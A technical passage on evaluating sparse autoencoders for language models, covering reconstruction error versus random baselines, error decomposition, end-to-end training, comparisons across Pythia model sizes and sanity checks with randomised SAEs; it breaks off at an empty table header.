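In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors did more damage than random errors of the same size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 small either with SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with the reconstructions as with the random points. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose something the host model depends on, and that squared error can understate the damage.

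Lee and Heimersheim reproduced the gap on about 2 million tokens but found that much of it came from the choice of random error. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, while real activations vary mostly in certain directions. Lee and Heimersheim tried two more realistic kinds:

- the difference between two random vectors drawn with the mean and covariance of real activations;
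- the difference between two real activations from other tokens.

Both kinds generally gave a KL divergence close to that of the SAE errors. In layer 6 it was nearly the same across SAEs with different L0, though the match varied considerably between layers.

The second-order formula gives a reason. For random errors of squared length $\varepsilon^2$, the average KL divergence is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\text{tr}(F)}{d} \;\text{ in uniform directions,} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\text{tr}(F\Sigma)}{\text{tr}(\Sigma)} \;\text{ with the activations' covariance } \Sigma,$$

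where $\text{tr}$ adds up a matrix's diagonal and $F$ is now an average over tokens. The second value is larger if the host is more sensitive in directions where its activations vary more. In the toy host, with variances of 9 and 1, sensitivities of 0.09 and 0.01 along the same directions would make it 1.6 times as large.

SAE errors in GPT-2 therefore seem about as harmful as other errors that resemble differences between activations, though they are more harmful than uniform noise. This evidence comes from averages on one small host model. Anyone with a new SAE can repeat the comparison by splicing in random errors with the same length as the SAE's errors and the same covariance as the activations. If the SAE's KL divergence were well above that baseline, it would mean that the SAE loses information that the host is unusually sensitive to.

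### What the remaining error contains

Even very wide SAEs leave some reconstruction error. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, list possible reasons: poor training, too few active latents, a dense part of the signal that sparse latents can't capture, or a wrong assumption behind SAEs.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, divided the error into parts to narrow this down. They used public Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60 and different numbers of latents $n$. The method has three steps:

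1. Fit a linear map that predicts the SAE's error vector from the original activation.
2. Add this prediction to the reconstruction and compute the FVU again. The variance still unexplained is the nonlinear error, $h$.
3. Fit the SAEs' ordinary FVU with a curve that falls towards a constant as the number of latents grows, $\text{FVU}(n) = a\,n^{-b} + c$.

The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, and the constant $c$ was above it. This gives three parts:

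| Part | Size | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | $a\,n^{-b}$ | Features that a wider SAE would learn |
| Linear error | $c - h$ | Predictable from the activation, but still there at any width |
| Nonlinear error | $h$ | Not predictable by a linear map |

For example, if the FVU is 0.30, the fitted constant 0.22 and the nonlinear error 0.15, then absent features account for 0.08 and linear error for 0.07. The linear map predicts both parts, so only the fitted curve separates them.

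Several results support the distinction between linear and nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues took an SAE with about 16,000 latents, whose linear and nonlinear errors were similar in size, and trained a new SAE on each error. The SAE for the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. Engels and colleagues also kept the decoder fixed and searched for better latent activations on each token. This reduced the total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder doesn't explain the nonlinear error.

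The nonlinear error behind the floor in FVU also increases the host model's loss. Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction before splicing it in, and each part reduced the added loss roughly in proportion to its size.

The floor is an extrapolation from a limited range of widths at one L0. If the trend continues, adding latents at that L0 will not bring the FVU below $c$. More active latents or a different design could still give a lower FVU, and the nonlinear error fell as L0 rose. This error also seemed to fall somewhat with width in layers 9 and 31 of the same host, although few SAEs were available there. The exact fractions aren't directly comparable with pooled scores, because Engels and colleagues average the explained variance over dimensions.

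The floor doesn't show that the host has features no SAE could represent, either. Engels and colleagues predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error from the outputs of SAEs on the host's preceding components, so some of that error is related to structure that other SAEs capture.

### Training on the host's output

End-to-end SAEs, which Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, train directly on the host model's predictions. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this training as minimising the KL divergence between the host's normal predictions and its predictions with the SAE spliced in, with TopK to enforce sparsity.

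A reconstruction can have low KL divergence and still differ from the original activations, because different activations can lead later layers to the same predictions. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs generally have a large squared error despite their low KL divergence. One variant also penalises errors in the activations of later layers, which discourages the SAE from reaching the right prediction through different activations in those layers. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests on GPT-2, the latents of both types of end-to-end SAE had no stronger effect on predictions than those of ordinary SAEs.

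The method is also expensive, since every training step has to run the host twice and send gradients back through it. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and switched to a combined loss for the last 25 million tokens:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{MSE} + \alpha\,\text{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}.$$

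The code recomputes $\alpha$ on every batch, so both terms contribute equally and the total stays on the scale of the original MSE. This rescaling matters because the two losses differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the host, layer and normalisation. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this short phase removed 20 to 50% of the added loss. It generally matched or beat full end-to-end training on the same number of tokens, except at $k = 20$, where it had not converged.

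Low-rank adapters, which add a small trainable change to existing weights, also helped. An adapter with a rank of only 2 achieved more than half the gain when applied to the SAE. Adapters in the host's own weights also reduced the added loss, but then the SAE no longer describes the original host. Combining the methods brought little further improvement, so they probably correct the same error. Part of an ordinary SAE's added loss comes from a simple mismatch with the host, so a high added loss doesn't necessarily mean that the SAE's dictionary is bad. Karvonen's results on the SAEBench tests were mixed.

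After such training, the added loss is no longer an independent check, and a low average can hide damage to particular abilities. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 SAEs designed to preserve what simple readouts can recover from the activations. On ordinary text, their KL divergence was 1 to 3% lower than that of matched SAEs trained on squared error. But on 2,048 prompts where the host must identify which of two people receives something, their accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower. If an SAE is meant for studying a particular behaviour, the splice test should include prompts that require that behaviour.

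## Reading the score for a small host model

An FVU of 0.1 at $k = 64$ would be unremarkable in a host with 128 dimensions and excellent in one with 4,096. Sixty-four numbers are half of those needed to specify a vector of length 128, but only 1.6% of those needed for a vector of length 4,096. Host size also affects how the variance spreads across directions and how well the host predicts text without an SAE. These effects can change the score in opposite directions.

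### A fixed k in vectors of different length

The formulas for an untrained TopK SAE isolate the effect of length. They depend on the host only through $s = (k/d)\,m$, where $m$ is the mean square of the $k$ largest of $n$ standard normal draws and depends on $k/n$. So two hosts with the same $k/d$ and $n/d$ have the same expected FVU at step zero, whatever their size. If $k$ stays fixed as host size changes, the expected FVU changes a lot.

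The table gives calculated values for $k = 64$, assuming centred, normally distributed activations with equal variance in every direction. The two random-dictionary columns are for $n = 4d$, first with unit-length weights and then with the output rescaled to its best length.

| $d$ | $k/d$ | Random dictionary | Random, rescaled | PCA, 64 components | Axes in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
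| 64 | 100% | 2.59 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 50% | 1.65 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| 512 | 12.5% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 6.3% | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

PCA keeps the same 64 directions for every token. Each holds $1/d$ of the variance, so the FVU is $1 - k/d$. The last column is for a dictionary of $2d$ latents, one along each coordinate axis and one pointing the opposite way. TopK then keeps the 64 coordinates with the largest absolute values on each token, which leaves

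$$\text{FVU} = 1 - \frac{k}{d} - 2c\,\varphi(c),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $c$ is the cut-off that a share $k/d$ of the coordinates exceeds in absolute value.

At $d = 128$, the coordinate axes explain 93% of the variance, even though they contain no information about the host. An SAE that gets the same score on a host of that width may therefore have learned nothing about the host.

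The first two columns move in opposite directions in small hosts. The untrained output is far too long when $k$ is a large share of $d$, so the FVU starts high, and correcting the length alone brings it from 2.59 to 0.35 at $d = 64$. A steep early drop is therefore even weaker evidence of learning in a small host than in a large one. (The formula leaves out a term that matters only for very short vectors. At $d = 64$, including it would lower the starting value by about 0.1.)

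The variance of real activations is not spread equally across directions. This leaves the random-dictionary columns unchanged on average but improves PCA's score a great deal. If the variance of the $i$-th component is proportional to $1/i$, 64 components leave 0.13 of the variance unexplained at $d = 128$, 0.30 at $d = 512$ and 0.47 at $d = 4{,}096$. The random dictionary therefore measures how much reconstruction comes from $k$ and $n$ alone, and PCA measures how much the host's own geometry adds.

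### When k approaches d

At $k = d$, a TopK autoencoder can reconstruct every activation exactly. If its dictionary consists of the coordinate axes in both directions, at most $d$ latents have a positive pre-activation on any token, so TopK keeps all of them. This holds for any host model, even one whose activations are pure noise.

Trained SAEs start to approach such solutions well before that point. Gao and colleagues looked for them in GPT-2 small, where $d$ is 768, by measuring how often the 768 most active latents fire. Dense latents became common from about $k = 256$, a third of $d$, and especially at $k = 512$. At $k = 512$, adding latents no longer reduced the error much, single latents predicted labelled properties of text less well, and removing one latent no longer had a sparse effect on the host's output. Results from one host aren't enough to tell whether the threshold depends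 on $k/d$. If it does, $k = 64$ reaches it in a host with about 190 dimensions.

The usual advice to compare SAEs at L0 values from 20 to 200 assumes a wide host. At $d = 128$, the top of that range exceeds $d$. The SAEBench suite uses L0 targets from 20 to 640 on two hosts. An L0 of 640 is 83% of $d$ in Pythia-160M, which has 768 dimensions, but 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues also plot a PCA baseline that keeps every component, so it reconstructs perfectly at an L0 of about $d$. On Pythia-160M that point lies just beyond the densest SAEs, so a near-perfect score means little at that density.

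The same number of latents is also a larger multiple of $d$ in the smaller host. SAEBench uses about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on both hosts, which is 5, 21 and 85 times $d$ in Pythia-160M but 2, 7 and 28 times $d$ in Gemma-2-2B.

### Measured baselines in four Pythia models

The Pythia models share their training data and differ mainly in size, so they are a good test of these effects. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs with $k = 64$ and $n = 4d$ on the middle layers of four of them. Their two PCA baselines also use 64 coefficients. Fixed PCA always uses the components that follow PC1, while adaptive PCA uses the best 64 for each token. All the scores below are content FVUs.

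| Host | $d$ | $k/d$ | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE | SAE ÷ fixed PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 12.5% | 0.336 | 0.211 | 0.116 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 8.3% | 0.439 | 0.304 | 0.151 | 0.34 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 3.1% | 0.660 | 0.528 | 0.229 | 0.35 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1.6% | 0.745 | 0.639 | 0.282 | 0.38 |

The SAE's content FVU is 2.4 times as high in the largest host as in the smallest. Fixed PCA's error grows by almost the same factor, so the SAE's error is roughly a third of PCA's in every host. Most of the trend therefore reflects how much variance 64 coefficients can capture in each host rather than the quality of the dictionaries.

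The choice of baseline affects the conclusion. The SAE's error is 55% of adaptive PCA's in Pythia-70M and 44% in Pythia-6.9B, so the larger host's SAE looks better on this comparison. Adaptive PCA is the closer match to TopK because both choose directions separately for each token, but it has at most $2d$ signed directions to choose from, while the SAEs have $4d$.

Training may also have favoured the small hosts. All four SAEs were trained for the same number of steps, and the share of latents that Delisle and Tan counted as live fell from 98% in Pythia-70M to 80% in Pythia-1.4B and 56% in Pythia-6.9B. Part of that fall comes from their definition of a live latent, which had to be active on at least about 0.1% of tokens. The average latent is active on 3.1% of tokens when $n$ is 2,048 but on only 0.4% when $n$ is 16,384, so a fixed threshold excludes more latents in a wider dictionary.

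Gao and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in a series of models that share GPT-4's design. At $k = 32$, larger host models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the number of latents grew. The activations were normalised, so tokens with extreme activations couldn't dominate the total error.

On raw activations, total FVU can show the opposite trend to content FVU. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, total FVU fell from 0.020 in Pythia-70M to 0.009 in Pythia-1.4B, while content FVU doubled.

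### When the larger host looks almost solved

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, Obiohagwu's 2026 research log, examines this opposite trend in the host's predictions. The main experiment trained 36 TopK SAEs, one for each combination of two hosts (Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M), three depths and six values of $k$ from 8 to 256. Each SAE had $32d$ latents and was trained on 10 million tokens. The evaluation used 200 held-out sequences of 256 tokens.

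The log measures damage by splicing the reconstruction into the host and dividing the new loss by the clean loss. The headline result is for the middle layer at $k = 8$:

| | Pythia-70M, layer 3 | Pythia-410M, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.807 | 0.961 |
| Squared error per token | 43.7 | 161.3 |
| Variance per token | 226.7 | 4,131.1 |
| Relative error norm | 0.509 | 0.576 |
| Rise in loss, relative to clean loss | 66% | 77% |

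The squared error in Pythia-410M is 3.7 times as large as in Pythia-70M, but the variance is 18 times as large, so the FVU drops from 0.19 to 0.04. But the typical token is reconstructed no better, as measured by the relative error norm. This norm averages 0.576 in Pythia-410M, so the squared error is, on average, at least a third of a token's squared norm, compared with at least a quarter in Pythia-70M.

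The log attributes the gap to the growth in variance, and its own geometry measurements allow a more specific explanation. It gives the participation ratio, which is $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ when component $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the variance. Since $w_1^2 \le \sum_i p_i^2 \le w_1$, the ratio puts bounds on PC1's share:

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}} \;\le\; w_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{PR}}}.$$

The ratios are 3.96 for the middle layer of Pythia-70M and 1.18 for the middle layer of Pythia-410M. PC1 therefore accounts for 25 to 50% of the variance in Pythia-70M and 85 to 92% in Pythia-410M. If the SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost exactly, the content FVU is 0.26 to 0.39 in Pythia-70M and 0.26 to 0.50 in Pythia-410M. The larger model's apparent advantage would then come almost entirely from PC1.

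The participation ratio can drop abruptly from one layer to the next. In Pythia-410M it is 112 at layer 4 and 2 at layer 5. Comparing layer 4 of one host with layer 5 of another could therefore produce a large difference in FVU even if the SAEs did not differ.

A second experiment added Pythia-160M at the middle layer. The table gives variance explained, followed by the rise in loss relative to the clean loss.

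| $k$ | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.810, 63% | 0.907, 67% | 0.961, 73% |
| 16 | 0.855, 42% | 0.924, 46% | 0.968, 47% |
| 32 | 0.891, 27% | 0.938, 30% | 0.974, 28% |
| 64 | 0.922, 16% | 0.951, 19% | 0.979, 19% |

Variance explained increases with host size in every row, but the rise in loss increases steadily with size only at $k = 8$ and $k = 16$. Pythia-410M with 8 active latents explains more variance than Pythia-70M with 64, but its loss rises by 73%, compared with 16% for Pythia-70M.

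Obiohagwu also used interpolation to estimate the smallest $k$ that limits the rise in loss at the middle layer to 15%. It was 71 in Pythia-70M and 98 in Pythia-410M, or 117 and 188 for a 10% limit. The required $k$ grew by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 while $d$ doubled, so using the same $k$ made the task harder for the larger host, and using the same $k/d$ would have made it easier. This is the best available argument for reporting both $k$ and $k/d$, though the SAEs had not finished training.

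### What more training tokens changed

All the SAEs were trained on the same number of tokens, but those for Pythia-410M had twice as many latents. With $k = 8$, the average latent was active about 4,900 times during training in Pythia-70M and 2,400 times in Pythia-410M. In both hosts, most latents were unused. Obiohagwu retrained three of the SAEs on more tokens to check whether this explained the result.

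| Host, middle layer | $k$ | Training tokens | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 10 million | 62% | 27% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 10 million | 50% | 29% |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 100 million | 95% | 10% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 100 million | 94% | 8% |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 10 million | 13% | 66% |
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 50 million | 44% | 33% |

At $k = 32$, the larger host was harder to preserve in the original runs, but longer training reversed the order. The original result therefore came at least partly from undertraining, as noted in the log. At $k = 8$, where the original gap was largest, only the smaller host has a longer run, so the two hosts can't yet be compared after longer training. That run halved the rise in loss but lowered the FVU only from 0.19 to 0.14, and 56% of the latents were still unused at the end.

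The log is not peer reviewed, and it reports only one SAE per setting, so an effect of host size can't be distinguished from random variation between training runs. Its score is 100 minus the percentage rise in loss. The 95% intervals account only for the choice of evaluation text, and at $k = 8$ they overlap, running from 17 to 47 points for Pythia-70M and from 5 to 38 for Pythia-410M. Obiohagwu relies instead on the sign of the difference, which was the same for all six values of $k$ in the first experiment. But all six comparisons use the same two hosts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than six independent results.

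The finding about variance is much better supported than the finding about loss. It follows from the measured error and variance, and it matches what Delisle and Tan found with different SAEs and text.

### A higher clean loss

A small host model has a higher loss even before splicing, which affects every score that divides by a loss. Delisle and Tan's splice results for the four Pythia models illustrate this. The last column is calculated assuming that ablation would raise the loss to 10.8 nats, the loss of a uniform guess.

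| Host | Clean loss | Added loss | Relative to clean loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.54 | 0.176 | 3.9% | 97.2% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.95 | 0.159 | 4.0% | 97.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.19 | 0.108 | 3.4% | 98.6% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 0.238 | 8.0% | 97.0% |

The SAE for Pythia-70M adds more loss than the one for Pythia-160M, but the increase is a slightly smaller fraction of the clean loss because Pythia-70M has a higher clean loss.

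The same problem affects the research log's headline. A 66% rise in Pythia-70M is larger in nats than a 77% rise in Pythia-410M if Pythia-70M's clean loss is more than 1.16 times Pythia-410M's. On Delisle and Tan's text, Pythia-70M's clean loss is 1.15 times that of Pythia-160M and 1.42 times that of Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-410M is between Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B in size, so its SAE probably added less loss in nats at $k = 8$ than Pythia-70M's did.

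Loss recovered divides by the gap between the clean and the ablated loss. If the ablated loss were the same for every host, a weaker host would have a smaller gap, and the same added loss would lower its score more. The effect is slight when ablation raises the loss to 10.8 nats. An added loss of 0.1 nats then gives a score of 98.4% in Pythia-70M and 98.7% in Pythia-6.9B. With a milder ablation that raises the loss to only 7 nats, the scores are 95.9% and 97.5%.

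In practice the ablated loss varies too, so the gap can be as large in a small host as in a bigger one and must be measured separately in each host.

Small hosts are also unreliable for ranking SAE designs on tests of known concepts. Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction trends were consistent between Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, but results on tests of labelled concepts differed substantially. SAEs with a hierarchical dictionary were better at isolating an unwanted correlation, such as one between gender and profession, on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the smaller host itself represents such concepts less robustly.

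### Published scores for small hosts

The table collects scores for hosts with at most 1,152 dimensions. All are for the residual stream, and layers count from 0.

| Host ($d$) | Layer | $n$ | $k$ or L0 | $k/d$ | Total FVU | Content FVU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (512) | 3 | 2,048 | 64 | 12.5% | 0.020 | 0.113 | Delisle and Tan |
| Pythia-70M (512) | 3 | 16,384 | 64 | 12.5% | 0.078 | – | Obiohagwu |
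| Pythia-70M (512) | 3 | 16,384 | 8 | 1.6% | 0.137 | – | Obiohagwu, 50 million tokens |
| Pythia-160M (768) | 6 | 3,072 | 64 | 8.3% | 0.010 | 0.149 | Delisle and Tan |
| Pythia-160M (768) | 6 | 32,768 | 32 | 4.2% | 0.063 | 0.189 | Delisle and Tan, public SAE, 512-token texts |
| GPT-2 (768) | 6 | 3,072 | 64 | 8.3% | 0.004 | 0.141 | Delisle and Tan |
| GPT-2 (768) | 8 | 32,768 | 32 | 4.2% | 0.177 | 0.182 | Delisle and Tan, public SAE, normalised activations |
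| Pythia-410M (1,024) | 12 | 32,768 | 64 | 6.3% | 0.021 | – | Obiohagwu |
| Gemma 3 1B (1,152) | 7 | 16,384 | 58 | 5.1% | 0.061 | 0.130 | Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope 2 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1,152) | 13 | 16,384 | 61 | 5.3% | 0.124 | 0.274 | Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope 2 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1,152) | 22 | 16,384 | 62 | 5.4% | 0.200 | 0.273 | Delisle and Tan, Gemma Scope 2 |

The total scores can't serve as a target for a new SAE. The first two rows are for the same layer of the same host at the same $k$, but the SAE with eight times as many latents has almost four times the FVU. PC1 probably explains this too. It held 82% of the variance in Delisle and Tan's short texts, and 25 to 50% according to the log. Correcting the second row for PC1 gives a content FVU of 0.10 to 0.16, which includes the first row's 0.113.

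The total FVUs in the two GPT-2 rows differ by a factor of 40, mostly because one set of activations is normalised. Their content FVUs differ by less than a third. In Gemma 3 1B, the total FVU rises by 60% from layer 13 to layer 22 while the content FVU stays the same, because PC1 holds a smaller share of the variance in the later layer.

Content FVUs between 0.11 and 0.19 are typical of the Pythia-70M, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 SAEs with $k$ of 32 or 64. This range is a rough guide because the list is short and most of it comes from one evaluation on Wikipedia text.

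Other published scores for Pythia-70M don't fit the pattern. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports variance explained of 0.70 to 0.82 on the model's residual-stream layers, with 32,768 latents, $k = 32$ and 100 million training tokens. Obiohagwu's SAE, with the same $k$, half the latents and a tenth of the training tokens, reached 0.89 at layer 3. More latents and more training should raise the score, so the text, the treatment of extreme tokens or the definition of the score must differ enough to outweigh both.

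### A procedure for comparing hosts of different sizes

A fair comparison fixes the following before anyone looks at the scores.

1. **Choose layers by relative depth.** Layer 3 is the middle of Pythia-70M, which has six layers, but near the start of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24. Relative depth is only a starting point, because extreme activations can appear between one layer and the next. Measuring $w_1$ at the chosen layers and their neighbours shows whether both hosts are on the same side of that change.

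2. **Train at the same $k$ and at the same $k/d$, with $n/d$ fixed.** To compare a host of 512 dimensions at $k = 64$ with one of 4,096, the larger host needs one SAE with $k = 64$ and another with $k = 512$. The first comparison is fair if a token has about the same number of features in both hosts, and the second if that number grows in proportion to width. The truth is probably in between, so a conclusion that holds in both comparisons is much safer than one that holds in only one. Matching downwards has a limit. The equivalent of $k = 64$ at $d = 4{,}096$ is $k = 2$ at $d = 128$, which is too few latents to be informative.

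3. **Score the baselines on the same tokens.** The untrained SAE with its output rescaled costs one pass. Fixed and adaptive PCA need one decomposition of the covariance matrix and should use the same $k$ as the SAE. Dividing the SAE's content FVU by each baseline's, as in the table for the four Pythia models, removes much of the effect of width. If the trained SAE barely beats adaptive PCA, its low FVU says little about sparse features.

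4. **Train to a comparable share of live latents.** Equal token counts favour the smaller host when $n$ grows with $d$. Increasing the tokens roughly as $n^{0.6}$ is a reasonable first guess, based on the convergence results from GPT-2 and GPT-4. The count of live latents needs the same evaluation sample in both hosts and a threshold relative to $k/n$, so that the wider dictionary isn't penalised. The sample must also be large enough. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes dictionaries that take less storage, trains on 200,000 tokens from Pythia-70M and counts dead latents on 5,000, which is too few to tell a rare latent from a dead one.

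5. **Report the parts of each ratio.** For reconstruction, these are the squared error per token, the variance per token and $w_1$. For the splice test, they are the clean, spliced and ablated losses in nats. With these numbers, a reader can recompute any of the scores and see whether a difference between hosts comes from the numerator or the denominator.

6. **Use several seeds and put host size to the test on more than two hosts.** With two hosts, any difference between them lines up with size.

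7. **Judge the final layer separately.** In a six-layer host it is a sixth of the network, so an average over layers gives it a lot of weight. Its output goes straight to the final normalisation and the output matrix, and no later layer can compensate for an error. In one of Delisle and Tan's experiments on Pythia-1.4B, the loss with the SAE spliced in was 3.23 nats at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23, the last, although PC1 held only 11% of the variance there. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which trains one SAE on all layers of a host at once, found another exception in Pythia-70M. The FVU generally fell as the number of latents grew, but at the last layer it rose again for the widest SAEs, along with the share of dead latents.

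Comparing the final layer of one host with an earlier layer of another is especially misleading. The late-depth results in the research log compare layer 5 of Pythia-70M, which is its last, with layer 20 of Pythia-410M, which is not. Loss recovered is also harder to interpret at the final layer. It becomes negative whenever the reconstruction raises the loss more than the ablation does, although Karvonen and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1. Zeroing the residual stream at the final layer makes the host give the same prediction everywhere, and a poor reconstruction can produce a higher loss than that by making the host confidently wrong.

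## Testing whether a good score reflects learned features

An SAE can beat the PCA and random-dictionary baselines in the previous section without having found any feature of its host model. One way to check is to replace trained weights with random numbers and see how much of the score remains. Researchers have done this with the SAE's weights and with the host's.

### SAEs with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary SAEs with three kinds that training can only partly change:

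- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, while training adjusts everything else.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments use SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160. The last three columns show results from tests of the latents, which are explained below.

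| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

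These rows roughly divide the trained SAE's 85% into three parts. The uniform frozen decoder explains 43%, close to the 41% that the step-zero formulas predict for an untrained dictionary of this size with its output rescaled. About half of the trained SAE's score therefore comes from being able to choose 160 of 73,728 directions for each token. Drawing the random directions with the activations' covariance adds 14 percentage points. Only the remaining 28 points require directions found by training.

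The soft-frozen decoder seems to contradict this, since it explains 79% of the variance with directions that stay near their random start. *Sanity Checks* argues that such a dictionary can't represent the host's features, because the chance that a given feature direction has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with any of the starting directions is below $10^{-300}$. It proposes lazy training as the explanation, in which an SAE reduces its error through small adjustments to random directions. In support of this, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of training, when most of its decoder directions had barely moved. By the end of training it explained 86%.

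But a limit of 0.8 still lets a latent move far from its starting direction. Let $r$ be that starting direction and $f$ a feature direction perpendicular to it. The direction $0.8r + 0.6f$ meets the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have one of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a great deal about the host's features. Tighter limits of 0.9 and 0.95 lowered the variance explained to 73% and 69%. Even the tightest limit allows a cosine similarity of 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, and that small freedom raises the variance explained by 26 points over the uniform frozen decoder. The fully frozen decoder is therefore the better baseline for learned directions.

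### How the random SAEs did on tests of their latents

For the interpretability test, a language model wrote a description of each of 200 latents from the texts that activated it most. A second model used the description to predict which of 100 new texts would activate the latent. Random guessing scores 0.5. The fully trained BatchTopK SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

This test depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The soft-frozen SAE has a fully trained encoder, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant control. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for random directions. The test may be too easy, because half of the texts activate the latent and the other half are random texts that don't, so a latent that responds to one common word would score well.

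Sparse probing takes a labelled concept, such as a profession or sentiment, picks the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. With tens of thousands of latents to pick from, some will correlate with the concept by chance. The covariance-matched frozen decoder scored only about 0.03 below the trained SAE when the classifier used one latent, and about 0.05 below when it used five.

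The editing test, RAVEL, copies latent values from one token to another. A successful edit might make the host model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the target attribute changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. The frozen decoders' scores of 0.55 and 0.56 are therefore poor, and the trained SAE's 0.72 is clearly better. At layer 19 of the same host, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines 0.49 to 0.51. Because none of these scores is much above 0.5, the similarity between trained SAEs and baselines at that layer is uninformative.

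*Sanity Checks* concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and editing, but each match uses the baseline that did best on that test. The soft-frozen decoder matches trained SAEs on editing but is 0.06 behind on one-latent probing, while the frozen decoder matches them on probing but is behind on editing. Across 30 comparisons on three host layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30, but did significantly better at one-latent probing in only 21 and at editing in only 20. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons are too imprecise to show that the baselines and trained SAEs perform equally well.

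This criticism doesn't refute the narrower claim that a good score on these tests isn't enough to show that a dictionary was learned. *Sanity Checks* presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

### Tests with known features

Synthetic activations allow a direct check because the experimenter chooses the features. In *Sanity Checks*, each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so their latents could have matched the true features one to one.

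When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (whose nested groups of latents must each reconstruct the activation) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

An explained variance of 67% is barely above a trivial baseline. These activations are sums of many random directions, so they are roughly normal, with equal variance in every direction. The coordinate-axis dictionary from the previous section would explain 65% of their variance with 20 of 100 coordinates. Computing this baseline would have shown that the score was no evidence of learning.

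In a second version, feature frequencies spanned more than four orders of magnitude. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The FVU hardly changes when an SAE misses the rarest features, because they carry so little of the variance. The chosen frequencies imply that the most common 8% of features carry about 55% of the variance and the most common 43% carry about 99%, so an SAE could miss more than half of the features and lose only about one percentage point of variance explained.

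SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features, gives a more favourable picture of reconstruction. The table shows results for the same four designs at an L0 of 20. The last column is the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent.

| Design | Variance explained | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
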